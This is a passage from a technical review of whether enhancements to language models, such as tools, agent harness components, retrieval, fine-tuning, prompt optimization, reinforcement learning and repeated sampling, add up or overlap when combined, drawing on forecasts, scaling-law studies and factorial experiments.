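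With all six techniques, a 300-million-parameter model solved 7.5 percent of the problems, more than the billion-parameter model without them, which had taken about six times the compute. Drawing a million samples instead of a thousand raised the small model's score further, above that of a 9-billion-parameter model that used the same techniques with a thousand samples and had taken about 100 times the compute to train.

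Davidson and colleagues' estimates for combined enhancements were the highest in their survey, but they considered each one too unreliable to conclude that combining works well. They still expected diminishing returns and proposed controlled experiments on different combinations. They also wanted to know whether there is a limit to how much enhancements can improve a given model.

### A forecast built on assumed overlap

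Lifland and colleagues had no data on how much the techniques' gains overlapped, so they guessed in order to get a total for their forecast. They raised each new technique's gain to an exponent between 0, for no additional gain, and 1, for full multiplication. They gave Toolformer a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3 because it resembled earlier tools, which raised the running total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16. They gave majority voting an exponent of 0.9 because it seemed largely independent of other ways to choose an answer.

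They then combined the totals for five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choice of solutions and training data. The formula multiplies the largest total by the second largest raised to the power 0.6, the third largest raised to 0.6², and so on. With their totals for late 2023 (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16), it gives about 45,000. Multiplying the totals directly would give about 860 million.

Their central estimate was that enhancements add one order of magnitude of compute-equivalent gain per year. This estimate uses a constant of 0.6 to account for overlap between enhancements, an assumption they described as arbitrary. A constant of 0.3 lowers the rate to 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, and 0.8 raises it to 1.6, a nearly threefold range. They also scaled gains down by intuition to suit an undefined "average task", and did not hold constant the compute that enhancements use when a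 model runs.

ReAct is an agent design that alternates reasoning with actions, and LATS is a later design that searches over many possible actions. Lifland and colleagues assumed that LATS had made ReAct redundant, but one of their data points suggested otherwise. On HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several documents, they estimated a gain of 4 from ReAct, 400 from LATS, and about 1,850 from the two combined, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. The estimate is shaky because they derived the 400 from a 39-point lead that they attributed to LATS alone, whereas Davidson and colleagues read the same 39 points as the lead of LATS over ReAct. Both groups also converted points to compute using a line drawn through just two models, whose training compute is not public.

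### Predicting gains from a model's other scores

Later reanalyses used many more models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 public pretrained models from 21 families. Training compute is a poor common measure for such a mixture, because some families turn it into ability more efficiently than others. They therefore measured capability from the scores themselves, in three steps:

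1. Put the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming into one table. Principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages that best summarise a table, showed that three such averages capture about 97 percent of the variation. The first alone captures nearly 80 percent.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from these three numbers to the score on the task of interest. In log-odds this is a straight line, log-odds = *β* · *S* + *α*, where *S* holds the three numbers and *β* and *α* are the same for all families.
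3. Convert the result into the compute that a model from one reference family, Llama 2, would need to do equally well. This works because *S* rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute within each family.

To study an enhancement, they fitted one curve to scores without it and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves at each level of capability is the gain at that level. They studied chain of thought and self-consistency (here, a majority vote among five chains of thought) on GSM8K, which they left out of the capability measure. They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and tested the predictions on 30 stronger ones.

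The predictions were fairly accurate, and more accurate than predictions from training compute or model size. The gain from chain of thought grew strongly with capability, while the extra gain from voting changed much less. Part of the growth may be a floor effect, because the weakest models solve almost no GSM8K problems with either prompt. Ruan and colleagues had published their formulas in advance, and the formulas predicted the results of 20 later models reasonably well, though they were somewhat inaccurate for plain prompting.

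Gains from chain of thought depended on the kind of capability a model had as well as the amount. Models with better knowledge and programming scores gained more, but better common-sense scores did not necessarily help. The Phi models, trained on synthetic text, and the DeepSeek-Coder models, trained on code, began to benefit earlier than other families, but their gains then grew more slowly. A single curve of gain against model size would not show these differences. The study provides less evidence on compounding because it measured voting only on top of chain of thought.

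Later papers have extended the method but haven't clearly made it more accurate. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates underlying skills with a fuller statistical model, but a simpler formula based on compute and model family predicted scores slightly better. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applies the idea to repeated refinement on 18 physical tasks. It reports that public test scores are related to how much a system improves and when, but this finding is tentative because it is based on only six systems.

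### The best score at each level of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how good a model can become after post-training, given its pretraining compute. Using about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. They avoided the maximum because a single unusual model can set it. For example, one derivative of a billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best derivative of the same model scored 8 percent.

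Post-training raised scores most on those MATH problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. It raised scores much less on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. This pattern held across the whole range of pretraining compute.

If new fine-tuning methods kept adding to old ones, the best score at a fixed level of compute should keep rising. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it barely moved on four of the six tests between mid-2024 and early 2025. Nearly all the additional models they tested, some from as late as March 2026, still scored no higher than the curves fitted to the earlier models. Maths was the main exception, but the best scores there rose mostly among models trained with a lot of compute. This suggests that recent gains in maths are larger for stronger base models, although better pretraining data could have produced the same pattern. The tests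 used a fixed procedure without tools or harnesses, so the plateau applies only to changes in the weights.

### Gaps in the published record

Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a larger plain model when the smaller enhanced one compares well with it. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they found on each test, which raises their estimates further. Ruan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by running the chain-of-thought and voting tests themselves on every model.

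Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. For example, Davidson and colleagues compared Orca with ChatGPT, which differ in design and training data as well as compute. Observational scaling laws allow for differences in efficiency between families, but they assume that all models within a family are equally efficient and that no test questions leaked into the training data.

Neither correction can make up for unpublished results. Testing whether two enhancements overlap requires all four scores for the pair, and testing how scale affects that overlap requires those scores at several model sizes. Papers that introduce a technique usually report only the steps that led to their best system. Agent leaderboards that list the same models with several harnesses come closer to providing the needed scores, but they include only the pairings that someone chose to submit.

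## Experiments that switch components on and off

A factorial experiment tests every combination of a system's components, so it provides all four scores needed to check any pair for overlap. Two components need 4 tests, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. Most papers run fewer tests by using one-at-a-time ablation, in which the researcher removes one component from the finished system, records the drop in score, and puts it back before removing the next. Five components then need only 6 tests.

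Those few tests can mislead. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of problems right. Adding a calculator raises that to 60 percent, as does majority voting, but using both still gives 60 percent because they correct the same mistakes. Removing either one from the full system changes nothing, so the ablation makes both look useless, even though removing both would lower the score by 20 points.

### Five agent components in all 32 combinations

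*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five common parts of an agent harness, each a short block of text in the model's instructions. On HotpotQA, the planning block told the model to identify what information was still missing before each action. The tools block defined commands to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer. The memory block told the model to keep track of what it had found, and the structured reasoning block set a format for each step. The reflection block told the model to check after each step whether it was getting closer to the answer. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer.

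| Components (HotpotQA) | Llama 3.1 8B, one run | Llama 3.1 8B, mean of ten runs | Llama 3.1 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, tools alone had an average score of 0.233, compared with 0.177 for all five components together. Tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs, and the 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.102. Liu reports ten-run averages for ten combinations that add other components to tools. All ten scored lower than tools alone, six of them significantly.

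Adding components helped at first on GSM8K word problems. Tools alone solved 22 percent, tools with reflection 33 percent, and tools with structured reasoning and reflection 43 percent. Adding memory to those three made little difference (42 percent), but adding planning as well cut the score to 24 percent.

The single 8B run on HotpotQA also shows that removing a component from the full system can lead to the opposite conclusion from adding it to a simpler one. Removing structured reasoning from the full system lowered the score from 0.210 to 0.142, so it appears useful in an ablation. But adding it to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217.

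Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's ten-run average score by 0.040 but raised the 70B model's score by 0.072. This difference in direction would hold on any score scale. The 70B figure is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one run on 100 questions, with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits.

The 70B model also gained more from all five components together than the 8B model did. At 8B, the effects of adding each component separately to the bare model sum to 0.283, but adding all five together raised the score by only 0.163. At 70B, the separate effects sum to 0.232 and the joint gain was 0.271. The best combination at 70B still scored higher than all five together (0.441 against 0.372), but the difference was not statistically significant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398. A model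 that strong may already do what the extra instructions describe, or it may ignore them, and the scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Shapley values and diminishing returns

If a component's effect depends on what is already in the system, no single number fully describes its contribution. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a reasonable average. It is the change in score from adding the component, averaged over every order in which all the components could be added.

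Suppose a model scores 20 percent with no enhancements, 40 with enhancement A, 30 with B and 45 with both. A adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. B adds 10 or 5, so its value is 7.5. The two values sum to the total gain of 25 points. Shapley values remove the dependence on order that made the list of AlphaCode's six techniques hard to interpret, but calculating them requires a score for every combination.

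| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA (8B) | Shapley value, GSM8K (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), an earlier paper that applied the method to agents, reports that combining modules with higher Shapley values consistently raises success. Liu's GSM8K results agree with this, since the best combination includes the three components with the highest values. On HotpotQA, however, combining tools and structured reasoning, the two components with the highest values, did no better than using tools alone.

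Liu also tested for diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A set of components is submodular if adding a component to a larger system never helps more than adding it to a smaller system contained in the larger one. Overlap between components produces this pattern. When it holds, someone building an agent can add components one at a time and stop once no single addition helps, because no group of additions will help either. Complementary components break the pattern, so one that looks useless now may become useful after another is added.

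### An additive model and effects that change sign

Two of Liu's results are hard to reconcile. An additive model, which gives each component a fixed effect whatever else is present, explained 91.6 percent of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores at 8B, and adding a term for every pair of components worsened predictions for combinations left out of the fit. Yet 183 of the 325 possible comparisons violated diminishing returns, and in 18 of the 20 largest violations, a component that did harm in a system with fewer components helped in one with more.

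The additive fit is less informative than it looks because whether a combination includes tools accounts for about 86 percent of the variance. The other four components' fixed effects explain only about 40 percent of what remains, and the rest could be interaction or noise. Tools dominate partly because, as Liu acknowledges, the tools block also contained the command for submitting an answer. Combinations without that block scored 0.043 on average, so a floor effect may hide the other components' effects.

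Noise could also account for many of the sign changes. If every component had a fixed effect and the scores were noisy, about half of the comparisons would violate diminishing returns, and the observed rate was 56 percent (183 of 325). Liu concedes that this rate is not distinguishable from chance and relies instead on the median ratio between a component's gains in smaller and larger systems, which was 0.52. That is not decisive either, because noise alone pushes most such ratios below 1 when both gains are near zero.

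The main example of a component's effect changing sign was not reproduced in repeated runs. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when only tools were on, but raised it by 0.094 when planning, tools and reflection were on. The increase depends on a score of 0.254 for all four components together, and that combination averaged 0.170 over ten runs. The decrease also shrank on repetition, to 0.018, which is not statistically significant.

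One interaction holds up better in the ten-run averages. Adding structured reasoning to tools lowers the score by 0.018, and adding reflection to tools lowers it by 0.040. If these effects simply added up, all three components together would score 0.175, but they scored 0.220. Reflection may therefore do less harm when the model has a format for its reasoning, although this gap looked almost three times as large in the single run.

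Only the HotpotQA experiment at 8B was repeated. All other results come from single runs of 100 questions, and a combination's score varied between runs by a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is as large as many of the effects in dispute. The best of the 32 combinations also probably scored highest partly by chance, which would exaggerate its lead over the full system.

The Shapley values for GSM8K sum to 0.24, the full system's entire score, so the bare model scored zero. Liu's best combination reached 43 percent. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) reports 72.7 percent for Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the same model, with a plain prompt to reason step by step. Liu's experiment limited each step to 256 tokens (word fragments), and a model that runs out of room or fails to submit its answer in the right format gets no credit. The experiment may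 therefore measure how well components compensate for a restrictive set-up more than how much they add to a model that works normally.

Liu also claims that a search adding one component at a time would stop after adding tools on GSM8K and miss the best combination. The scores contradict this, since adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22 to 33 percent, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43 percent.

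### Retrieval with fine-tuning

Components can obviously interfere with each other when they are all instructions in one prompt. Retrieval, by contrast, changes the model's input, while fine-tuning changes its weights. *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer et al., 2024) tested both on GPT-4 with questions about farming in Washington State, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers in two ways.

| Grading method | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
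|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a guideline | 75% | 81% | 80% | 86% | 11 | 11 |
| Share fully correct | 36% | 45% | 60% | 61% | 33 | 25 |

The gains from fine-tuning and retrieval add exactly when answers are graded by the guideline. They overlap under the stricter standard, where fine-tuning adds only 1 point to a model that already has retrieval. The questions and systems were the same, so the difference comes from the grading criterion. The guideline scores have uncertainties of 2 to 5 points, so it is partly luck that those gains add exactly.

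The gains from fine-tuning and retrieval should overlap because of how Balaguer and colleagues made their training data. They drew the questions from a collection of farming documents and had a smaller model answer them using retrieval. Fine-tuning therefore taught GPT-4 some of the same facts that a search could fetch. A search can also fetch facts that training missed, which may be why retrieval tends to beat fine-tuning at recalling facts. In *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) ran the same four conditions on BMW's car manuals and defect reports, and retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning.

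Developers can also fine-tune both models in a retrieval system, the one that finds passages and the one that writes the answer. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that training the two models separately, together or in two phases improved results about equally.

### Better prompts with further training

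Automatic prompt optimization searches for instructions and worked examples that raise a model's score. Soylu and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning. Their prompt optimizer ran the model on training questions, kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer, and tested which of them worked best as examples in the prompt. Their fine-tuning step trained the model on its successful attempts. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives gains in points over the plain model. In the combined runs, prompt optimization came before training.

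| Task and model | Prompts alone | Training alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning (Soylu and colleagues)** | | | | |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 19.1 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B | 20.1 | −1.0 | 19.1 | 19.5 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 15.3 | 3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 5.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
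| **Reinforcement learning (Ziems and colleagues)** | | | | |
| Sorting bank queries, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Sorting bank queries, Qwen3 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Hiding private data, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Hiding private data, Qwen3 8B | −0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Finding evidence (HoVer), Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Finding evidence (HoVer), Qwen3 8B | 8.7 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 10.9 |

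In all five rows where each method alone gained at least 2 points, the joint gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In five of the seven rows where one method alone had almost no effect, the joint gain was larger than the sum. Noise exaggerates this pattern, because a starting score that is low by chance inflates both separate gains, so the error counts twice in the sum but only once in the joint gain. Across the six reinforcement-learning rows, the joint gain averaged 7.1 points and the sum averaged 8.6.

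The two HoVer rows differ most. With Qwen3, combining the methods gained much less than the sum of their separate gains, while with Llama 3.1 it gained almost twice that sum. Both results also hold in log-odds and when error rates or accuracies are multiplied. The shortfall with Qwen3 is far larger than the spread between repeated runs, but chance could explain much of the surplus with Llama.

Even so, there is good reason to expect better prompts and reinforcement learning to complement each other. The form of reinforcement learning that Ziems and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As *P²O* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same pass-or-fail grade. If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, only about 11 percent of groups of 12 independent attempts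 contain a success. If a better prompt raises the success rate to 10 percent, about 72 percent of groups contain one. Better prompts can therefore make the training more effective, which is how Ziems and colleagues explain their combined gains.

Combining two enhancements can produce very different scores depending on which is applied first. On a small test of classifying iris flowers, Soylu and colleagues raised Mistral's score from 26 to 67 percent when they fine-tuned first and then optimized the prompt, but only to 31 percent in the reverse order.

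### Which failures each enhancement fixes

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) optimized the whole harness along with the weights. A strong model repeatedly rewrote the harness code for a small one, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, and the small model trained on its own correct attempts. On 60 competition maths problems, the small model initially scored zero because it never produced a final answer the grader could read. Harness search alone raised the score to 0.4 percent and training alone raised it to 15.4 percent, so the combined score would be 15.8 percent if the gains simply added. Training fully and then searching for a harness gave 15.6 percent, while alternating short phases of each gave 24.8 percent.

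Before training, nearly 96 percent of the replies hit the length limit. Training cut this to 31 percent, because every correct attempt the model learned from had finished within the limit. Harness search tried response caps and a final step to recover an answer, but neither stopped the model from writing overlong replies. After a little training, the same kind of search raised the share of readable answers by 3.5 points, using a tenth of the attempts that had previously raised it by 0.6. The exact scores warrant some caution because Kim and colleagues report each method's best test result from its whole run.

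Their search task shows overlap and complementarity side by side. Training alone and harness search alone each scored 38.3 percent, and alternating them scored 48.3. The starting score is needed for an additive prediction, but Kim and colleagues measured three sources of failure separately:

- Both methods taught the system to use the required answer format, with peaks of 97 and almost 100 percent, so the second could add next to nothing.
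- Harness search raised the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 27 to 61 percent, while training improved it only modestly.
- When the system had found such a document, it gave the right answer at best 80 percent of the time with training and 57 percent with harness search.

Two enhancements that both fix formatting errors overlap because they correct the same failure. Finding a document and reading it are separate stages of the task, so improvements to them can multiply. Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling probably also overlap, since both make a system more likely to submit an answer the model could already sometimes produce.

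Combinations that do worse than one of their parts need another explanation. Liu suggests that each instruction added to the input leaves less of the model's attention for the others. Some evidence is consistent with this. On 19 questions, the 8B model answered well with tools alone and badly with all five components. No single component caused the harm in every case, and on 13 of the questions, adding one component was harmless while adding another was not. In a preliminary test, changing the order of the instruction blocks also changed some scores substantially.

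Liu tried to rule out length as the cause by replacing components with meaningless text of the same length. The padded prompts scored between 0.02 and 0.03, about as low as prompts without tools, so the comparison mostly confirms that the model needs its tools. A better control would keep the tools, add padding as long as the other four components, and compare the result with the full system. The cause would be length if the padding did as much damage as the real instructions, or the instructions' content if it did less.

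## Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning on checkable answers give the clearest test of whether enhancements overlap, because both gain most from problems that a model solves on only some attempts. Researchers have also measured the two separately and together on many models, which is rare for a pair of enhancements.

### Pass@k and a worked example

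Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random subset of *k* answers contains at least one correct one. This probability is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

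Suppose a model succeeds 30 percent of the time on each problem in half of a test and never on the other half. One attempt per problem solves 15 percent of the test on average. Twenty attempts solve about 50 percent, because the chance of twenty failures on a solvable problem is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1 percent. This assumes a perfect selector, which always recognises a correct answer. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on the solvable half from 30 to 90 percent and leaves the other half at zero.

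| | One attempt | Twenty attempts, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 50% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning alone gains 30 points and repeated sampling alone gains 35, but combining them gains 35, not the 65 expected if the gains added. Training is still useful because one attempt by the trained model is about as good as six or seven by the untrained one.

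A program can act as a nearly perfect selector when it can check answers, as with unit tests for code. Otherwise, developers use majority voting or best-of-n. A vote succeeds if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most answers are wrong. In the example, a large enough vote does almost as well as the perfect selector if the wrong answers are scattered. But if 40 percent of attempts on each solvable problem give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that answer and the score falls from 15 percent towards zero. Voting helps in this case only after training: training alone gains 30 points and voting alone loses 15, but together they gain 35, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

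Best-of-n submits the answer that a scoring model rates highest. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results can get worse with more samples. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scoring model overrates, and best-of-n favors such answers.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether real training behaves like the worked example. For maths, they compared base models, which had only been pretrained, with versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on six maths tests. They made similar comparisons for programming and for maths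 with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves, and these runs provide all four scores needed to check whether the gains overlap. The table shows results on 821 competition problems that they kept out of the training data. Sampling alone raised the score by 58.9 points.

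| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | | |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 73.8 | 58.1 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.8 | 56.4 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 77.0 | 53.7 |

After 150 steps, training had added nothing to the score with 256 attempts, as in the worked example. After 450 steps, it had lowered that score by 5 points, or about 43 problems, but still improved the score with a single attempt. Because training helps at one attempt and hurts at 256, no change of score scale can remove this crossover. Repeated sampling still added 36 to 43 points to the trained models' scores. Five other reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

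A model given many attempts at a maths problem may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which would make the base model look better than it is. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

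Training can make a model lose solutions because it reinforces the approaches that already succeed most often, which makes rarer ones rarer still. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces this loss to the first steps of an answer. On the number puzzle Countdown, training made the model much less likely to start alternative approaches, but the model could still complete them once it had started. Changes aimed at those first steps restored up to 38 percent of the solution coverage without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

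### Whether training solves new problems

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this argument against Yue and colleagues' interpretation. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100 percent. More training on the problem can raise single-attempt accuracy but cannot meaningfully raise pass@256, and it keeps narrowing the range of answers. Most updates in ordinary training go to such problems.

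Chen and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 20 passes through a training set. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one attempt, and fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent with 256 attempts. When they trained only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed, accuracy with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their version of the algorithm penalises wrong answers even when there is no right answer to reward, so the model could still learn from those failures.

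Longer training is the other proposed remedy. Nvidia trained ProRL, a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models, with unusually long reinforcement learning and measures to keep the answers varied. Its developers concluded that this had expanded what the model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which some of ProRL's developers co-wrote, later compared ProRL with its base model problem by problem, using thousands of attempts on most tests. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the base model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL succeeded 96 percent of the time and the base model 12 percent, yet both reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts. Long training does therefore produce some new solutions,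 but in this case they were fewer than the losses.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they found problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across the five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases that the base models had failed, 226 became solvable.

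In these studies, "never solved" means not solved in a fixed number of attempts. A model with a 0.2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so it might solve the problem in a second batch without any training. But chance alone would produce about as many losses as gains, and Cai and colleagues' totals imply only 38 losses.

Cai and colleagues' result has two other weaknesses as evidence about reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, and some base scores look too low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, solved 3.3 percent of the AIME 2025 competition with one attempt and 10 percent with 256. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested the same model and two others on recent contests, and majority votes by the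 three averaged 78.4 percent. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the model may have reached its output limit or given answers the grader could not parse, in which case some of the gain came from better-formed replies.

Even ordinary training does not always lower accuracy at large *k*. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that training raised accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent with one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 percent with 256. Training and repeated sampling together added 38.9 points, close to the 39.8-point sum of their separate gains. However, this training was mild, adding only 3.3 points to single-attempt accuracy.

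### Supervised examples and composed programs

Maths tests don't show what a model had already learned during pretraining. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, avoided this problem by using a task on which the base models scored zero. The models had to write programs that transform grids of numbers by chaining operations from a library of 119. Ma and Anand used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 programs worked on held-out grids.

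The result depended on whether the training examples truly required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, can be replaced by a single 180-degree rotation. Ma and Anand filtered out such shortcuts and chose example grids that no simpler program could explain. Supervised fine-tuning on 250 of these examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on two-step programs from 0 to 33.6 percent. Training on randomly chosen two-step programs, or on more one-step examples, yielded at most 2.2 percent.

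Reinforcement learning could not replace these examples. A model that had seen only one-step programs still scored zero on two-step ones after reinforcement learning, because it had no successes to reinforce. After fine-tuning on two-step examples, reinforcement learning added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, the same overlap with repeated sampling as in maths. It also did not extend the ability to three or four steps, whereas 250 three-step examples raised the three-step score from 1.0 to 9.2 percent.

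The models in Qu's experiments on chained skills also needed some teaching first, but reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. Ma and Anand note that their result differs from earlier ones on simpler nested functions. The evidence that a model needs supervised examples when it never succeeds by itself is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general limit on what reinforcement learning can add afterwards.

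### What voting still adds to reasoning models

Pass@k shows what a perfect selector could gain, and actual selectors gain less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) used a second model to pick the most consistent answer among samples from each of two Gemini 2.5 models. The gains were much smaller than the 17.9 points that voting added to PaLM on GSM8K. Twenty samples added 0.4 points for Flash-Lite on HotpotQA, and 15 samples took Pro from 98 to 99.6 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Loo concludes that sampling has become wasteful for strong models. Yet it removed 80 percent of Pro's errors, compared with 41 percent of PaLM's. This comparison doesn't establish how the benefit of voting changes with model strength, because the tests differ and Pro had only a handful of errors to correct.

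*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives a better comparison, testing votes among eight answers on eight open models. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but it removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other tests, it removed 16 percent of the reasoning models' errors and 9 percent of the others'. The gain in points therefore shrinks as accuracy nears the ceiling, but the share of errors removed holds steady or grows.

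Althoubi also switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match, and so harder to outvote. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model agreed rose from 30 to 49 percent. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37 to 14 percent across all the tests. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning during use, so it does not show how reinforcement learning changed the weights.

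Voting can hurt weak models on hard problems, while strong models near the ceiling have little room to improve. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for two small models, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 and 66 percent of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that voting helps on easier questions and is neutral or harmful on the hardest. The gain in points should therefore rise and then fall as models get stronger on a given test. This would explain why gains from voting grew with size in the Minerva models but are small in today's reasoning models.

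Better selection could still improve accuracy considerably. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, a vote among 16 answers was right 78.4 percent of the time, but at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7 percent of the time. A perfect selector would add 9.3 points, but it could not correct the 57 percent of wrong votes in which none of the answers was correct. Drawing more samples does not close the gap between the vote and a perfect selector. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B gave 32 answers to each trivia question instead of 16, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 86.0 to 87.9 percent, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 76.8 to 77.1 percent. Best-of-n, using a score read from the model's internal activity, reached 77.8 percent with either number of answers.

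### When the two complement each other

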